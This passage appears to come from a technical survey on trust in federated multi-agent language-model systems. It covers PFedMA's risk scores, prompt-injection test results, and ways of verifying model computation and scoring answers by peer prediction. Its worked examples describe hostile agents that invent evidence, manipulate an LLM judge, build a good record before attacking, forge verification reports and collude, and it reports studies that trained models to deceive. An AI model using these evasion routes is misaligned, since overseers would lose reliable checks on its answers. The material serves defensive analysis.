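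$$\text{pooled score} = 0.3 \max_j x_j + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} x_j$$

For the evidence score, the judge rates how strongly the evidence supports each claim, how verifiable the evidence appears, and whether the items of evidence are consistent with one another. The paper's formula subtracts the sum of these three ratings from 1, which could give a score as low as −2. Li and colleagues intend the score to stay between 0 and 1, so the example below subtracts the average instead. A claim without evidence scores 1. The server pools the claims in the same way as the sentences.

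The consensus score is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between the client's final answer and the other clients' answers. Software calculates it without the judge. The server adds the three scores to get the reply's risk:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Intent} + \text{Evidence} + 0.3 \times \text{Consensus}$$

PFedMA excludes any reply whose risk exceeds a threshold τ. Consensus has a small weight because disagreement alone does not show that a reply is unreliable.

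### Four hospitals

Suppose four clients answer the earlier question about a premature newborn's antibiotic. The correct dosing interval is 36 hours. The neonatal unit and the children's hospital both answer 36 hours, with good evidence. A careless hospital answers 8 hours and makes two claims, one with no evidence and one with a single item that barely supports it. A hostile client answers 12 hours, invents plausible evidence, and uses one of its five sentences to urge the server to disregard the other replies. To keep the arithmetic simple, identical answers have a similarity of 1, different answers have a similarity of 0, and τ is 0.8.

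| Client | Intent | Evidence | Consensus | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal unit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.30 | Kept |
| Children's hospital | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Kept |
| Careless hospital | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.15 | Excluded |
| Hostile client | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | Excluded |

The careless hospital's only item of evidence gets 0.1 for support, 0.2 for verifiability and 1 for consistency, because there is nothing for it to contradict. The average is 0.43, so the claim scores 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. The other claim scores 1, which makes the mean of the two 0.783, and the pooled score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.783 = 0.85.

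The judge scores the hostile client's manipulative sentence 0.9 and its other four sentences 0, so the client's intent score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.40. Without that sentence, the client's risk would fall to 0.60 and the server would keep the reply. The intent score can detect an attempt to manipulate the server, but not a false answer argued in an ordinary way.

PFedMA detects false answers mainly through the evidence score. However, the judge rates verifiability from the reply alone, without the right answer or outside sources, so a client that invented records of 40 newborns could get a good evidence score.

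Pooling also dilutes a single bad sentence. If the hostile client wrote 50 sentences instead of five, its intent score would drop from 0.40 to 0.28. Using only the highest sentence rating would prevent this, but then one misread sentence could exclude an honest client.

### What goes into a client's record

The server keeps a risk record and a capability record for each client. The risk record holds the plain average of each of the three scores over the client's past replies. When a reply passes, the orchestrator compares it with the client's previous passing reply and adds credit to the capability record for the abilities that have improved.

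Li and colleagues are inconsistent about whether excluded replies count. The formula in their main text updates a client's records only for replies that pass. In their appendix, every reply counts in the risk record, but only passing replies can earn capability credit. The appendix's rule is more sensible because it keeps a record of attacks that the server excludes. Suppose a client sends nine replies with an intent score of 0 and a tenth with a score of 0.9, which the server excludes. The client's average is 0.09 if the tenth reply counts and 0 if it doesn't.

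The capability record measures improvement, so a client whose answers are excellent from the start earns little credit, while one that starts with mediocre answers can earn more. Credit also never expires. A strategic client could exploit this by holding back at first.

New clients start with a risk record of zero, the best possible value. A client with a bad record could therefore improve it by registering again, although it would lose its capability credit. This is the problem that dues for newcomers are meant to solve.

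The orchestrator learns how to use the records through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. It gains reward when the final answer is right and when the merged answer improves between rounds. It loses reward for each client it asks and for selecting clients with high risk scores.

### Accuracy and attack results

Li and colleagues created 20 agent profiles covering 12 fields and distributed them among the clients. The agents ran on seven language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5. The table compares PFedMA with Fed-ICL, the earlier system by Wang and colleagues, and with KABB, a centralised method for choosing experts. All three used the same 20 experts and the same number of rounds.

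| Benchmark | PFedMA | Fed-ICL | KABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.53 | 79.33 | 77.51 |
| GSM8K | 86.60 | 85.04 | 85.66 |
| AIME24 | 76.67 | 74.78 | 71.93 |
| MedQA | 77.91 | 76.03 | 78.15 |
| MedMCQA | 69.80 | 69.34 | 72.05 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 77.65 | 73.51 | 72.38 |
| Average | 78.86 | 76.34 | 76.28 |

PFedMA beat Fed-ICL by an average of 2.5 points. The orchestrator was trained on questions from MATH and MedQA, and the largest gain was on MATH. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 2.0 points. KABB did better than PFedMA on both medical benchmarks.

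For the attack tests, Li and colleagues adapted one type of prompt injection from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of attacks on language-model agents. Prompt injection adds text to an agent's input that is meant to make the agent abandon its task and follow other instructions. Between 10% and 40% of the agents were malicious.

The attacks succeeded 30.80% of the time against PFedMA, 32.01% against EPEAgents, 36.20% against KABB and 49.30% against Fed-ICL. PFedMA improved greatly on Fed-ICL but beat EPEAgents by only 1.21 points, even though EPEAgents was built for another purpose. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it to limit privacy leaks by giving each agent only the information its role requires. PFedMA did complete more tasks when there was no attack, 85.50% compared with 82.84% for EPEAgents.

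Removing any one of the three scores worsened PFedMA's balance between resisting attacks and completing tasks, and removing all three worsened it most. This suggests that the scores detect partly different problems, at least for this type of attack.

### A judge that reads hostile text

The judge reads what each client writes, so a hostile client can try to manipulate the judge as well. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as graders can still be manipulated by the text they grade, and that no defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the choice of grading prompt alone can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

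PFedMA's judge is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small, 3-billion-parameter model. Its parameters stay fixed while the orchestrator trains, so training cannot teach it to give scores that suit the orchestrator. Fixed parameters do not protect the judge from hostile text, however. The orchestrator, which merges the answers, started from the same model, so wording that misleads the judge may also mislead the orchestrator.

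The consensus score is the only one that does not depend on the judge, and it adds at most 0.3 to a reply's risk. If a client got the judge to give it 0 for both intent and evidence, any threshold of 0.3 or higher would let its reply through, even if every other client disagreed. A threshold below 0.3 would stop that client, but it would also exclude an honest expert with perfect evidence if no other client agreed. Li and colleagues did not report any attacks aimed at the judge, so their results do not show how often such manipulation would succeed.

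### The expert nobody agrees with

Suppose the neonatal unit correctly answers 36 hours and the other three clients all answer 8 hours. The unit's consensus score is 1, and the other clients each score 0.33. If the unit's evidence score is 0.10, its risk is 0.40 and the server keeps its reply. If consensus had a weight of 1, the unit's risk would be 1.10 and the server would exclude its reply.

Even if the right answer passes the check, the orchestrator still has to choose it over an answer that three clients share. The disagreement also goes into the neonatal unit's risk record at its full value of 1, since the weight of 0.3 applies only to the threshold check. The more often the unit knows something the others don't, the worse this part of its record looks. The orchestrator might learn to correct for this, but its training data, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, may include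 few such cases.

Disagreeing with the majority is some evidence that a client is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone model was right in 25.5% of those splits. A small penalty for disagreement is therefore reasonable, but a server that always rejected the lone answer would discard the right one in about a quarter of such splits.

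He and colleagues also asked a language model to decide when to overrule the majority, and it did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier did better, using features such as how often each model changed its position and whether it introduced new arguments. When the classifier's overruling changed whether the answer was right, it corrected a wrong answer 81.2% of the time. PFedMA's orchestrator is a language model, so it may be similarly poor at identifying when a lone client is right.

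Agreement among medical agents can be especially weak evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases and found that agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.42% of cases, and that an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11%. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed from the start on 29% of the questions in a very hard medical exam, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 79.0% of those questions. PFedMA would give all eight answers a consensus score of 0 when they agree like this.

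Li and colleagues tried several values for the consensus weight and chose 0.3 because it balanced resisting attacks and refusing unsafe requests well. They did not test a well-informed client against a mistaken majority. The closest experiment varied how unevenly data were divided among 100 clients. Accuracy was 74.4% when the clients had similar data and 61.1% when the data were most uneven. Penalties for disagreement might explain part of the drop, but so might poor client selection or each client's weaker knowledge outside its own field.

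### A client that waits before attacking

A hostile client could answer honestly until it had a good record and then attack. The experiments on PFedMA do not cover this strategy, because Li and colleagues chose the malicious agents at random for each test question. An agent that was honest on one question could be malicious on the next, so its record was of little use for predicting what it would do.

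PFedMA's plain average would react slowly to such a client. After 50 replies with an intent score of 0, one reply with a score of 0.9 raises the average to only 0.018. The client's good record would not weaken the check on its next reply, since the same threshold applies to every client. But the record could lead the orchestrator to keep asking that client.

A record that covers only recent behaviour reacts faster. *DART* (2026) looks at an agent's last five tasks and permanently removes the agent if its rate of suspicious behaviour reaches 65%. If each task counts as either suspicious or not, a client that turned hostile after 50 good tasks would be removed after its fourth suspicious one, when its average over all 54 tasks would be only 7%. However, a client that misbehaved on three tasks out of every five would stay at 60% and never be removed.

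*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested patient attackers directly. The system combines an agent's record with a check of its current answer, and recent bad behaviour quickly affects the record. When the system detects suspicious behaviour, it restricts the agent for its next three tasks. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model, which requires knowing each agent's model.

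In the test, three of ten agents first built good reputations and then attacked while the group solved 100 programming problems. Zhang and colleagues ran eight versions that differed in which agents were malicious and whether all of them attacked at once. Compared with the best of seven other methods in each version, MiniRep won five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three problems out of 100, so the evidence that it handles patient attackers better than simpler methods is still weak.

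## Checking a report when the server does not know the answer

The audits in APSM need someone who knows the right answers. If nobody does, the server can at least check that a client's declared model produced the confidence number the client sent. It can also pay clients whose answers help predict other clients' answers, as in peer prediction.

### Rerunning the client's computation

People who rent a language model from a computing company have a similar problem, because the company could save money by secretly running a smaller model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. In a federation, the server would check the client the way the customer checks the company.

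As a model processes text, its last hidden layer produces a list of activations for each token (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Once every 32 tokens, the client takes the 128 largest activations and their positions. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends the coefficients as a fingerprint. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 per token, while sending all the activations would take 8,192 bytes per token.

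The server runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the client's finished answer together, then compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, where TOPLOC checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original work. Checking only a random sample, with penalties for invalid work, saves more time.

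Even an honest client's activations rarely match the server's exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and different chips use different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked its most probable next token.

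TOPLOC therefore uses the largest activations, which rounding affects least, and tolerates small differences. A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The server rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. The table shows how many exponents differed in the tests.

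| What the client changed | Exponents that differed |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the software that ran the model | At most 28 |
| Added a short instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. In the same paper's comparison, an earlier method, SVIP, wrongly accepted 3% of dishonest computations and rejected 4.4% of honest ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model, TOPLOC took the client 0.26 milliseconds per token and the server 81 milliseconds per check.

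Smaller changes to a model are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between a model at normal precision and one that stored its numbers in 8 bits. They also expect slight further training to be much harder to detect than a change of model. This weakness could matter in a federation, where a client's model may differ from its base model only by a small adapter.

### Text that the model did not write

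A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model produces those activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a client could write any text, run the declared model over it and send a matching fingerprint. For example, a hostile hospital could type "every 8 hours, confidence 99%" by hand, and this made-up report would pass the check.

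Their own method, Token-DiFR, makes this much harder by fixing the model's random choices. Most software picks each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the client and the server start from the same random seed, they get the same noise, so the server can work out which token the model should have picked. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, the server measured how far its total fell below the highest one. This was enough to almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens.

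A handwritten answer would normally contain many tokens that the model would not have picked. But the server should choose the seed, because a client that could try many seeds could send whichever answer it liked best.

### Keeping the prompt private

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the server to rerun the model on the client's prompt. In FERA, that prompt contains the client's private worked examples, which the federation exists to protect. A hospital could allow checks on prompts without private records, but these checks would not cover the answers that rely on those records, which are the ones the server needs from the hospital.

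A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a client prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. In *NanoZK* (2026), the private inputs include both the prompt and the model's parameters. The client first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that ties it to one set of parameters. It then proves each layer's calculation separately, so several machines can prove different layers at the same time. Other codes link each layer's output to the next layer's input, so the client can't switch to another text halfway through.

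These proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds, though checking it took only 2.4. To prove that someone trained a model as claimed, the newer *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also has to prove what the model computes on a given text. For 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

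Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM would need about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer, but they assumed a separate proof for every token. Verifying only token entropy would take less time, because a single pass over the finished text gives the entropy at every position. At 130.6 seconds per answer, a hospital could prove 1,000 answers in about 36 hours, though prompts full of clinical notes would take longer.

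*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much lighter check. The client commits to all the model's intermediate values, and the server inspects those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, and the process requires sending about 3.4 MB of data. However, the server sees some of the intermediate values, which might reveal something about the prompt.

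Trusted hardware is the most practical option at present. A chip with a trusted execution environment runs a program so that the computer's owner can't read or alter it, then signs a statement identifying the program. A hospital could run server-approved software on such a chip in its own building. The server would receive a signed confidence number but not the prompt.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that this protection reduced the throughput of NVIDIA's H100 chips by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured losses on the newer B200 of 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

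The slowdown is also larger if one chip has to switch between models, because it must encrypt and decrypt each model as it loads. In that case, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without the protection.

| Method | Cost to the client | What the server has to see |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token | Prompt and answer |
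| Trusted hardware, well configured | 1 to 8% of throughput | Answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Answer |

Trusted hardware requires everyone to trust the chip's maker, because a flaw in the chip could let its owner forge a signed report. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead, so they may be worth using for a few important questions even though they are slower.

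### True scores from misleading prompts

Proof of the computation would solve some of the problems with confidence reports. A client could no longer report an entropy of 0 when its model's entropy was 0.90. The server could also require every client to use the same temperature, so that different settings would not distort the comparison.

But the client still controls its private prompt. A hostile hospital could add an invented guideline stating that premature newborns need this antibiotic every 8 hours. The declared model would then answer "8 hours" with very low entropy, and the hospital could prove it had calculated the entropy correctly. A score from a hidden-state probe could mislead in the same way.

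The server could make tampering harder by having each hospital commit to its records before any questions arrive. A proof could then show that the examples in the prompt came from those records, so the hospital could not invent a guideline to suit the question. However, the hospital could still have included false records from the start.

An honest client can also send a correct proof of a misleading score. For example, the adult hospital correctly reported an entropy of 0.10, but its answer was wrong.

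### Scoring answers against one another

Peer prediction scores a client's answer by how well it predicts other clients' answers, regardless of how the client reached it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), their method was the first to make honesty a client's strictly best strategy, provided the other clients are honest, without anyone verifying the answers.

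Suppose yes and no are equally likely and two hospitals are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the first hospital says yes, the server forecasts a 68% chance that the second will too. The first hospital then receives the Brier payment for that forecast, 1 − (r − y)², where r is 0.68 and y is 1 if the second hospital says yes and 0 if it says no. If the second hospital is honest, the first can expect a payment of 0.782 for sending its real answer and 0.653 for sending the opposite.

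Unfortunately, the hospitals can earn more if both ignore the question and always say yes. Each then earns 1 − 0.32² = 0.898. The server also has to know the 68% in advance, a limitation that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces through the later research.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) scores clients' answers using only information from the clients. Each client gives its answer and predicts how the others will answer. The server rewards answers that are more common than the clients predicted. If 60% say yes after predicting 50% on average, a yes scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and a no scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. This favours honesty because a client that believes an answer tends to expect more agreement with it than other clients do. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*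 (2026) uses Prelec's score as a training reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

### Agreement beyond chance

With many similar questions, the server can do without both the predictions and the advance knowledge. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, build on a method that Dasgupta and Ghosh devised in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. The server compares two clients' answers to the same question k. It then takes the first client's answer to another question l and the second client's answer to a third question m. The payment is

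$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[a_k = b_k] - \mathbf{1}[a_l = b_m]$$

Here a and b are the two clients' answers, and each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards agreement, and the second subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The clients must not know which questions the server will use for each term. The table gives expected scores when yes and no are equally common.

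| Pair of clients | Match on the same question | Match across questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest and right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colluders that share a random answer to each question | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always saying yes no longer pays, but the colluders earn nearly three times as much as the honest pair without knowing anything about medicine.

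More generally, two clients that err independently and are right with probabilities p and q each expect (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2. In the five-client vote, the 90% expert would average 0.08 against its four peers, and each 60% client would average 0.035. Given enough questions, the server could therefore identify the expert without an answer key or confidence reports.

The incentive weakens when one answer is much more common than the other. If the right answer is yes only 5% of the time, clients' answers match more often by chance, and the expected score for two clients who are each right 80% of the time falls from 0.18 to 0.034. This could happen with questions about rare but dangerous drug interactions.

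Questions with more than two options need a further change, because neighbouring answers can be correlated. When one marker gives an essay a 1, another becomes more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Two markers could then earn more by reporting every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades from an online course provider and found that the condition that rules out this strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

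Correlated agreement counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Under this rule, no combination of strategies earns clients more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the question earns them less. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proposed using this rule to reward clients in federated training.

Like APSM, this rule does not cover outside motives, so it only makes a hostile client's lie more expensive.

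### Experiments with language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used three models of about 7 billion parameters to judge whether another model's answers were right. For each pair of judges, the server counted how often both said yes (a), both said no (d), or they disagreed, with a separate count for each judge being the one who said yes (b and c). It calculated ad − bc for each of two batches of questions and multiplied the two results to get the reward. If a judge always says yes, d and either b or c are zero, so ad − bc is zero and the judge gets no reward. The judges adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to increase their rewards.

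| Benchmark | Best alternative | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are large. The weakest judge on ARC-Challenge improved from 57% to 86%, and all three judges finished within about a point of one another. On GPQA, the final score is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the judges had a reason to deceive, so the experiment shows that the payments can improve noisy judges but does not test strategic ones.

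Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did include deceptive models. Their method also works on whole reasoning traces. A small language model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant, the source, earns

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

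If reading the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log 2.5, or 0.92. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) similarly has a language model estimate how much information agents' reports share.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Grading the answers directly with a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

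Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on information from the source, and this makes a misleading source easier to notice. In another test, they ran the same model with honest instructions and then with deceptive ones. The honest version scored higher on 44 to 81% of questions, depending on the models, so a single score is weak evidence of honesty.

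The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Drug questions depend heavily on knowledge, so a hospital federation would have to test the method on its own material first. A full evaluation of 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for direct grading.

### Colluders and clients with the same base model

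Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The deceivers had only been told to deceive and did not coordinate their answers to raise their scores.

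Under the simpler rule of Shnayder and colleagues, matching clients at random provides some protection. If two of ten clients agree on random answers, each is matched with the other only one time in nine and averages 0.056, well below the 0.18 it could earn honestly. But if one of them works out the answer honestly and both send it, they earn 0.50 when matched with each other and 0.18 when matched with anyone else, for an average of 0.216. Proof of the computation might not stop this, because the second colluder could put the first one's answer in its private prompt.

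Honest clients can produce the same pattern by accident if they run the same base model. Suppose every other hospital uses a model that is right 80% of the time, and all their copies make the same mistakes. A hospital that sends this model's answers expects a payment of 0.50. If it corrected the shared mistakes and was always right, it would match the others only 80% of the time and expect 0.30.

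Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that, given the true answer, the judges' errors are independent. They justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but separate copies of a model can still make the same mistakes. In one comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.9%.

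Using models from different companies may therefore not be enough. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran a small test of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but under peer prediction, the clients that disagreed with a shared mistake would have lost money.

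The server can partly correct for a shared model if it can run that model itself. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces this method to catch paid workers who copy answers from a chatbot. The server gets its own answers from the chatbot and groups questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it scores two workers by how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Two workers who always copy the chatbot have equal match rates, so they score 0. If the chatbot and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the honest workers' expected score is 0.115.

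In tests with five language models and two sets of human judgements, the method found copiers in mixed groups more reliably than the other methods compared. But two samples from the same model remained somewhat correlated after the correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can detect workers who simply copy some of their answers. Workers who combine their own answers with the chatbot's in more calculated ways may be detectable only with many checks against the truth.

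In a federation, this correction would reward hospitals for what they know beyond the base model, which is what the server needs from them. But it works only if at least two hospitals have that knowledge. If the neonatal unit's peers all repeat the base model's answers, the unit's expected score is 0 whether it is right or wrong. Without the correction, its expected score can be negative. If the unit is right 90% of the time about newborns and the others only 20%, because they follow adult practice, its expected score for honest answers is 0.8 × (−0.6)/2 = −0.24. Sending the opposite of what it believes would raise its expected score to 0.24.
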